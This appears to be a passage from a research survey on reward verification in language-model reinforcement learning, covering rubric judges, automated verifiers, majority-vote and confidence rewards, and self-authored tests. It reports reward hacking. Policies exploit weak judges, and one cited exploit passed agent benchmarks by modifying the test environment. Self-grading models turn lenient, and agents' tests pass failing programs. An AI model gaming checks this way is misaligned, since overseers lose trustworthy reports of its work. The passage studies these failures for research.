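| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from expert knowledge in the reference answers, which someone has to supply for each question.

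Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions that an answer checker would accept.

### How close can a checklist come to an exact check?

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) measured what a policy loses when a judge with a checklist replaces an exact verifier. It used instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. A language model turned each instruction into a list of yes-or-no questions, and a second model answered them for each response. The reward depended on the share of "yes" answers. The checking program served as the oracle.

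They trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere, and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of such instructions. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge raised the model's score from 73.89% to 85.00%. Training with the exact program instead raised it to 88.92%, so the judge and checklist produced about three-quarters of the gain that the exact program did.

The researchers then varied the checklist and the judge separately in shorter runs:

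| Source of the checklist | Score with 20B judge | Score with 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The policy before training | 75.07% | 80.97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41% | 84.00% |
| The true list of requirements | 85.90% | 86.58% |

With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, switching to the larger judge added 1.6 points, while keeping the small judge and giving it the true requirements added 3.5. A developer with a reasonable judge may therefore gain more from better criteria than from a better judge.

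Splitting a judgment into parts also reduces noise. If the judge's errors on *K* items are independent, the variance of their average is at most 1 ÷ (4*K*). With six items, that is about 0.04, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. But averaging also means that a response can still earn a reward when it breaks one of three requirements.

The smaller judge had a Youden's index of 0.14 when it judged whole responses and 0.59 when it judged single requirements. With this judge, training with checklists scored 3.4 points higher than training with whole-response verdicts. With the larger judge, whole-response verdicts scored 0.6 points higher. Some apparent errors on whole responses were reasonable objections about things the exact program could not check, such as whether a book counted as science fiction.

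Dash and colleagues also had the policy judge its own responses. The same parameters produced both the answers and the verdicts, so an update could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% as the judge came to approve almost everything. Training the judge on labeled verdicts, taking several votes and penalizing approval of failed responses prevented the collapse, but the best score was only 77.02%.

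### When the judge misreads a criterion

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias during training.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this growth in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also graded the responses, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of the medical criteria, and the strong judge on 8%.

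Every 25 updates, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Some of that rise may come from chance mistakes by the judge rather than exploitation, because these mistakes will make up more of the new credits once a policy has met the easy criteria. But the weak judge's rewards kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge also peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

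The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the response never stated, or accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for scores given when the required information is missing. Its method combines explicit checks for that information with rubrics that change during training, and it outperformed fixed rubrics on medical tasks.

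Stronger judges do not always solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies exploited judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained with judges that did reason found responses that also fooled the separate model used for evaluation. One of these policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test with such responses.

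### When the rubric omits what matters

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by having the same three-model panel compare medical responses from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

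The ratings made without the rubric suggest why. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, while less than 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

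These results show a correlation, and the researchers did not test the cause by retraining with more balanced rubrics. Adding warnings automatically may not be enough, since Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench score stayed at 37.2% when they removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the criteria are at fault, because it used the same judge for two sets of criteria. The trained model's medical responses scored higher than the untrained model's on criteria that rewarded coverage, but the same responses scored lower on criteria written by physicians. One response to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In dialogue and creative writing, however, two judges without rubrics preferred the trained model.

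Comparing the training judge with a stronger one on the same rubric can reveal misread criteria, but both will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Finding those omissions requires someone, preferably an expert in the subject, to judge the whole response without the rubric.

### Verifiers written by coding agents

When an AI agent handles refunds or repairs software, it changes databases and files, so a verifier can inspect those changes. But people have to write a verifier for each task, and these verifiers are often faulty. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on three agent benchmarks without solving any tasks, because the agent could modify the environment where the tests ran.

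Veritas, developed at ByteDance, uses a coding agent to write verifiers automatically. The agent sees the task and the starting state of its environment, but no solution and no attempts. The developers added three kinds of help:

- A list of the evidence that the verifier will receive, with an instruction to trust the final state over the agent's own account. An agent can write that it canceled a booking, but only the database shows whether it did.
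- A library of 19,603 rules that tasks often leave unstated, such as the need to confirm a refund with the customer first.
- Nine principles for writing the verifier, such as accepting correct work in an unexpected form.

The software then runs the verifier once. If it crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, the agent writes a new one.

Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of official verifiers, after removing tasks and attempts on which the official verifiers proved unreliable. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

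κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

When all the agents used the same language model, Veritas scored higher than seven general-purpose coding agents on all four benchmarks where a program could check the outcome. A missing verdict counted as an error. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, against 0.73 for the best of the others, and 0.47 against 0.39 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI's own coding agent did better than Veritas.

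The verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If a verifier accepts only one exact output when the task allows several, the policy gets no reward for the other correct solutions. The researchers have not yet tested these verifiers in training, and most of the attempts the verifiers judged were artificial, such as a reference solution with one file corrupted. Training would also push the policy toward wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

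### Do verifiers need to cover every subject?

If training on mathematics improved everything else, developers would not need verifiers for medicine or customer service. According to Patel, the AI companies' main bet is a version of this idea, that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce general skills such as planning and recovering from mistakes.

Cheng and colleagues tested how far mathematical training carries over to other tasks. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, then tested both on programming, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Both improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not everything else.

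The comparison shows that training on the same problems with the same verifier can help one model and harm another. This fits Cheng and colleagues' theory that performance on a task falls if the task needs strategies that training has made rarer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of model family, because the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not.

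Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than imitation did. Gemma got worse at every task outside mathematics after it was trained on mathematical solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Curves fitted to the first 200 reinforcement learning updates predicted mathematics scores well up to update 350, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

Dash and colleagues found transfer in the other direction, from instruction following to mathematics. Training on instructions, with no mathematics, raised Command R7B's score on MATH-500 from 87.6% to 90.2% when a judge used checklists. Training with the exact program produced a better instruction follower but raised the mathematics score only to 87.8%. The most accurate verifier for a task may therefore not be the one that most improves performance on other tasks, though this result comes from a single small model.

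A developer who relies on transfer still needs to measure it in each subject. A verifier for testing can be much slower than one for training. Each of Cheng and colleagues' 200-update runs required about 1.6 million verdicts, far more than doctors could provide. But a few hundred answers graded by doctors could show whether a model's medical advice had become clearly better or worse.

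## Can a model learn without a checker or an answer key?

A policy's own probabilities or votes can replace part of the verifier. If a reference answer exists but no program can compare free-form responses with it, the probability the policy gives to the reference can serve as the reward. This has worked about as well as a small learned verifier. Without a reference answer, the reward can only measure agreement among the policy's answers or its confidence in them. That often helps at first, but long runs tend to collapse unless something outside the policy checks at least some of the answers.

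### A reference answer but no checker

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a method called VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The policy writes its reasoning, and the software then inserts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer:

reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

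Computing it takes one pass through the policy and no second model.

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the exact-match reward on average. Suppose that, after a given piece of reasoning, the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time. An exact-match checker would give a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, averaging 0.3, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The expected update is the same, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of VeriFree's update is never higher.

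VeriFree's update also makes the reference answer more likely, in proportion to the reward. Two earlier methods gave this part of the update full weight regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning concluded that seven apples were left and the reference answer was 6, they would still train the model to write "6". VeriFree would barely do so, because "6" is improbable after that reasoning and the reward is therefore small.

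The match with exact checking becomes a weakness when an answer has several correct forms. Suppose the reference is 8/5, and sound reasoning leads the policy to write 8/5 in 8% of samples and the equally correct 1.6 in 90%. That reasoning earns a reward of only 0.08, while confused reasoning that leads to 8/5 in 20% of samples and to wrong answers in the rest earns 0.20. Gupta and Joshi describe this as trading the false positives of learned verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to a mathematics training set, scores improved only slightly. But most mathematical answers are short, and the main training set also kept only answers of fewer than seven tokens. The loss may be greater for longer answers, which can be phrased in more ways.

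The main training set had about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, while training with a 1.5-billion-parameter learned verifier raised it to 65.9%. For two smaller models, the two methods' scores were within half a point of each other. The learned verifier's reward also included penalties for format and answer length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the verifier.

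#### Longer answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can ruin the score. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) give an example in *RLPR*. Three tokens might have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products, 0.006 and 0.032, differ by a factor of five, but the means, 0.54 and 0.55, are almost equal. RLPR therefore uses the mean. It then subtracts the mean for the same reference answer when the policy gets no reasoning, so that words anyone could guess from the question earn nothing:

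reward = mean token probability with reasoning − mean token probability without reasoning

The software sets negative results to zero. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B, using the product instead of the mean cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 55.4% to 33.5%. However, the mean no longer equals exact matching, because reasoning that leads to a wrong answer can earn partial credit if it makes most of the reference's words more likely.

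Yu and colleagues had people judge responses to 50 general questions and 50 mathematical ones, then measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. Gupta and Joshi report that on the general questions, RLPR's reward ranked the correct response higher about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a learned verifier and 61% for rules. On mathematics, the rules already reached 95%. The responses came from a model that had not trained against the reward, so these results do not show whether a policy could learn to exploit it.

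Training on one wording can also make a policy less likely to produce others. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DARL* by having a language model reword reference answers without changing their meaning. They checked 2,000 of the rewrites by hand and found all valid. A policy trained with RLPR gave the rewrites less probability than one trained with their method, which adds a small bonus when the policy's answer is slightly less probable than the reference. The bonus raised the average on six reasoning benchmarks from 50.0 to 51.3. The method does not check whether the alternative answer is correct, because it treats a similar probability as a sign of a similar meaning.

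### Majority votes as labels

When there is no reference answer, the model's most common answer can be used instead. *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to a question, takes the most common final answer as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it. The model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers.

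Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Some Qwen models also improve with random rewards, so results from other models are more informative. Llama-3.1-8B went from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500, and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. The method did not always help, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

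At the start of training, Gupta and Joshi report, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. A small group shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the policy gives eight responses:

| Answer | Number of responses | Reward from the majority label | Reward from an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 42 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 17, 23, 35, 51, 68 | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

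The label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are right, because five wrong answers differ from the label and are correctly marked wrong. When the label is right, all eight rewards are right. If 37% of labels and 92% of all rewards were right, then about 87% of rewards were right on questions with a wrong label, so the policy's wrong answers must have varied widely.

This accuracy overstates the quality of the training signal, because the errors fall on the responses that drive the update. In the example, GRPO gives each response of "10" an advantage of +1.73 and the correct response −0.58. Youden's index is −0.29, and it is negative for any group with a wrong majority and at least one correct response. On questions where the majority is right, the index is 1, and what the policy learns there may carry over to the others. Zuo and colleagues saw signs of this in a run on AMC problems,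 where the majority answers used as labels became more accurate during training, along with single attempts.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of wrong labels. The policy's most common answer may be wrong, or a limited sample may favor a different answer by chance. Drawing more responses fixes only the sampling problem. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

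### Why longer runs collapse

A policy can earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that all rewards based only on a policy's own outputs "sharpen" it, making its initial preferences stronger. For an ideal policy with the KL penalty used in the earlier example (β = 0.25), rewarding an answer that the model initially gives 40% of the time would raise its share to 97%, which helps if the answer is right but does harm if it is wrong.

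Gupta and Joshi report that in one of their majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates, while the reported reward kept rising. Every self-generated reward that He and colleagues tested on a large training set eventually collapsed, by about 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the base model and much less on the training settings. The number of updates before collapse also predicted how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, so a short run without labels could help a developer choose a base model.

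Small training sets did not cause collapse, even when the majority answer was initially wrong on every question. This may be why TTRL worked on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. He et al. therefore consider such rewards suitable for adapting a model to a small set of questions, but not for large-scale training.

Majority-vote training can also make problems unsolvable without lowering average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which it made 21.6% of problems unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. Sharpening would produce this pattern because it removes correct answers that were in the minority.

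### Rewards for confidence and small gradients

Voting needs final answers that a program can extract and match, which rules out essays and most other open-ended responses. Confidence-based rewards avoid this requirement by using token probabilities. One common version penalizes entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens. The entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%, so the penalty is smaller in the second case. Another version, self-certainty, rewards token distributions that are far from uniform.

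A policy can earn confidence-based rewards by becoming confident about wrong answers. Computing confidence with a fixed copy of the model does not prevent this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy learned to exploit a fixed copy by about update 100, while a reward computed from the current policy kept working for all 150 updates. In longer runs elsewhere, rewarding the current policy's self-certainty also led to collapse.

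Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) use gradients instead in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*. For each response, their software computes the gradient that training on that response would produce. A small gradient suggests that the response already fits the policy well, so it gets a higher score:

score = −√(number of tokens) × size of the gradient

The square root corrects for response length. Contributions from different tokens partly cancel, so the average gradient fell from about 180 for responses of 250 tokens to 90 for responses of 1,000. Without the correction, the policy wrote increasingly long responses and its accuracy collapsed. After this correction, the software ranks the responses in a group and spaces their rewards evenly between −1 and +1.

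After training on mathematics problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5% when trained with a confidence-based reward and 67.1% with a reward based on reference answers. It started at 42.6%, but that probably understates its ability, because before training it scored 43% on grade-school problems while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 68%. Some of the improvement therefore likely came from learning the answer format. Wen and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models and did not compare their reward with a random one. The gradient also measures fit with the policy, not correctness, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent the collapse that He and colleagues observed.

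### When can a model judge its own solutions?

A policy can also judge its own solutions, but this provides useful information only if the policy judges better than it generates. Song and colleagues measure this as a generation-verification gap, which is the improvement in accuracy when a model filters its responses using its own verdicts (summarized in Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Verification Pay Off?*). Weaver's developers use the same name for a different quantity.

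Lu and colleagues' version, verifier gain, is the resampling ceiling described earlier minus the model's single-attempt accuracy. If a model is right 60% of the time and accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 60% of its wrong ones, the ceiling is about 69% and the gain is about 9 points. The gain is positive exactly when Youden's index is positive.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles and factual knowledge. Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging solutions from other model families. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks. More capable models were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions.

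Song and colleagues had reported that the gap grows with pretraining compute. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification in the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, but larger gains in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that the newer models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check finds little more. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families. These phrases are only rough evidence of checking, since a model can write them without checking anything.

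For facts, the gap depends on how much text a model has trained on. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer. More training usually closed the gap, but it opened again when training moved on to other facts, because the models forgot how to produce the answers sooner than how to recognize them. When the researchers changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one, so a policy that graded itself would reward outdated answers.

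#### Training a model only to judge

A policy that learns to judge solutions may also get better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. At each update, the policy solved a batch of mathematics problems, and a rule-based checker labeled its solutions correct or incorrect. The researchers selected equal numbers of each and rewarded the policy only for judging them accurately. They trained other copies with the usual rewards for correct solutions. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks after 1,000 updates.

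| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy: trained to solve | Accuracy: trained only to judge | Tokens per solution: trained to solve | Tokens per solution: trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training only on verdicts matched ordinary training at solving problems and produced shorter solutions. Ordinary training did not reliably improve judging. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it lowered accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 59.8% to 55.2%.

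The experiment still needed an answer key to label the verdicts. Without one, the policy's own verdicts have to serve as the reward. Early evidence from He and colleagues suggests that self-verification can keep improving a policy without the collapse seen with rewards based on votes or confidence, at least where checking is easier than solving. Where checking is not easier, the policy may become a more lenient grader, as happened when Dash and colleagues had a model grade its own instruction following.

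### Agents that write their own tests

The same conflict of interest arises when an agent writes both a program and the tests for it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play five Atari games, then revise both the programs and their tests over ten rounds. Each agent relied on its own tests to decide whether a program had improved. This was not reinforcement learning, because the models' parameters did not change.

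Seven models played five games each, giving 35 final programs. All 35 scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agents' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in a hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's programs passed all their own tests in every game, yet its Pong program got the lowest possible score. This can happen without cheating, because an agent that misunderstands a game can write a program and a test that share the same mistake.

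Stricter rules for the tests did not solve the problem. In Breakout, Guo and colleagues tried forbidding agents to weaken their tests and, separately, requiring each program to beat a trivial one. For four of the six models, each rule led to lower final scores than having no rule. The researchers then added an outside audit, which played the old and new programs in hidden games and rejected the new one if it was clearly worse. The agent learned only whether its program had passed. The audit raised the final score for all six models, in one case from 7.9 to 30.0. Revealing the audit scores to the agent never helped and usually made the results worse.

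Part of the benefit came from being able to keep the old program. In a smaller comparison with an equal number of revisions, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep the old program, and 15.4 with the outside audit. Scores varied widely between runs, so the added value of the audit is uncertain.

### A few outside checks

Self-generated rewards may need only a little outside verification. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that uses the proof checker Lean to confirm the policy's majority answer. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40, almost the same as the 35.56 it averaged when trained with the true answers. Results for two other models were similar. Although this is the translation system mentioned earlier, which accepts some wrong answers, requiring both a majority and a proof was evidently enough for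 training. The method works only for questions that a model can translate into formal mathematics.

For other questions, a developer can buy a few correct answers. In another study from the same survey, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Careful selection may help by correcting more wrong labels. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 30% of problems. Labeling a random fifth of all problems would leave 24% with wrong labels, while using the same number of labels only on problems with a wrong majority answer would leave 10%. Those problems are hard to find because a policy can be confident in a wrong answer.

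Even an inaccurate verifier can help if it is used only to weight votes. Suppose 4 of 16 responses give the right answer, 5 give the same wrong answer, and the other 7 are all different. A verifier approves 3 of the 4 right responses, 1 of the 5 that agree on the wrong answer, and 5 of the other 7, so only a third of the responses it approves are correct. If approved responses count double, the right answer wins by 7 votes to 6, whereas it would lose an unweighted vote by 5 to 4. Gupta and Joshi report that weighting votes with a verifier whose precision was 25% to 39% beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the responses it rejected made the results worse, presumably because many of them were correct.
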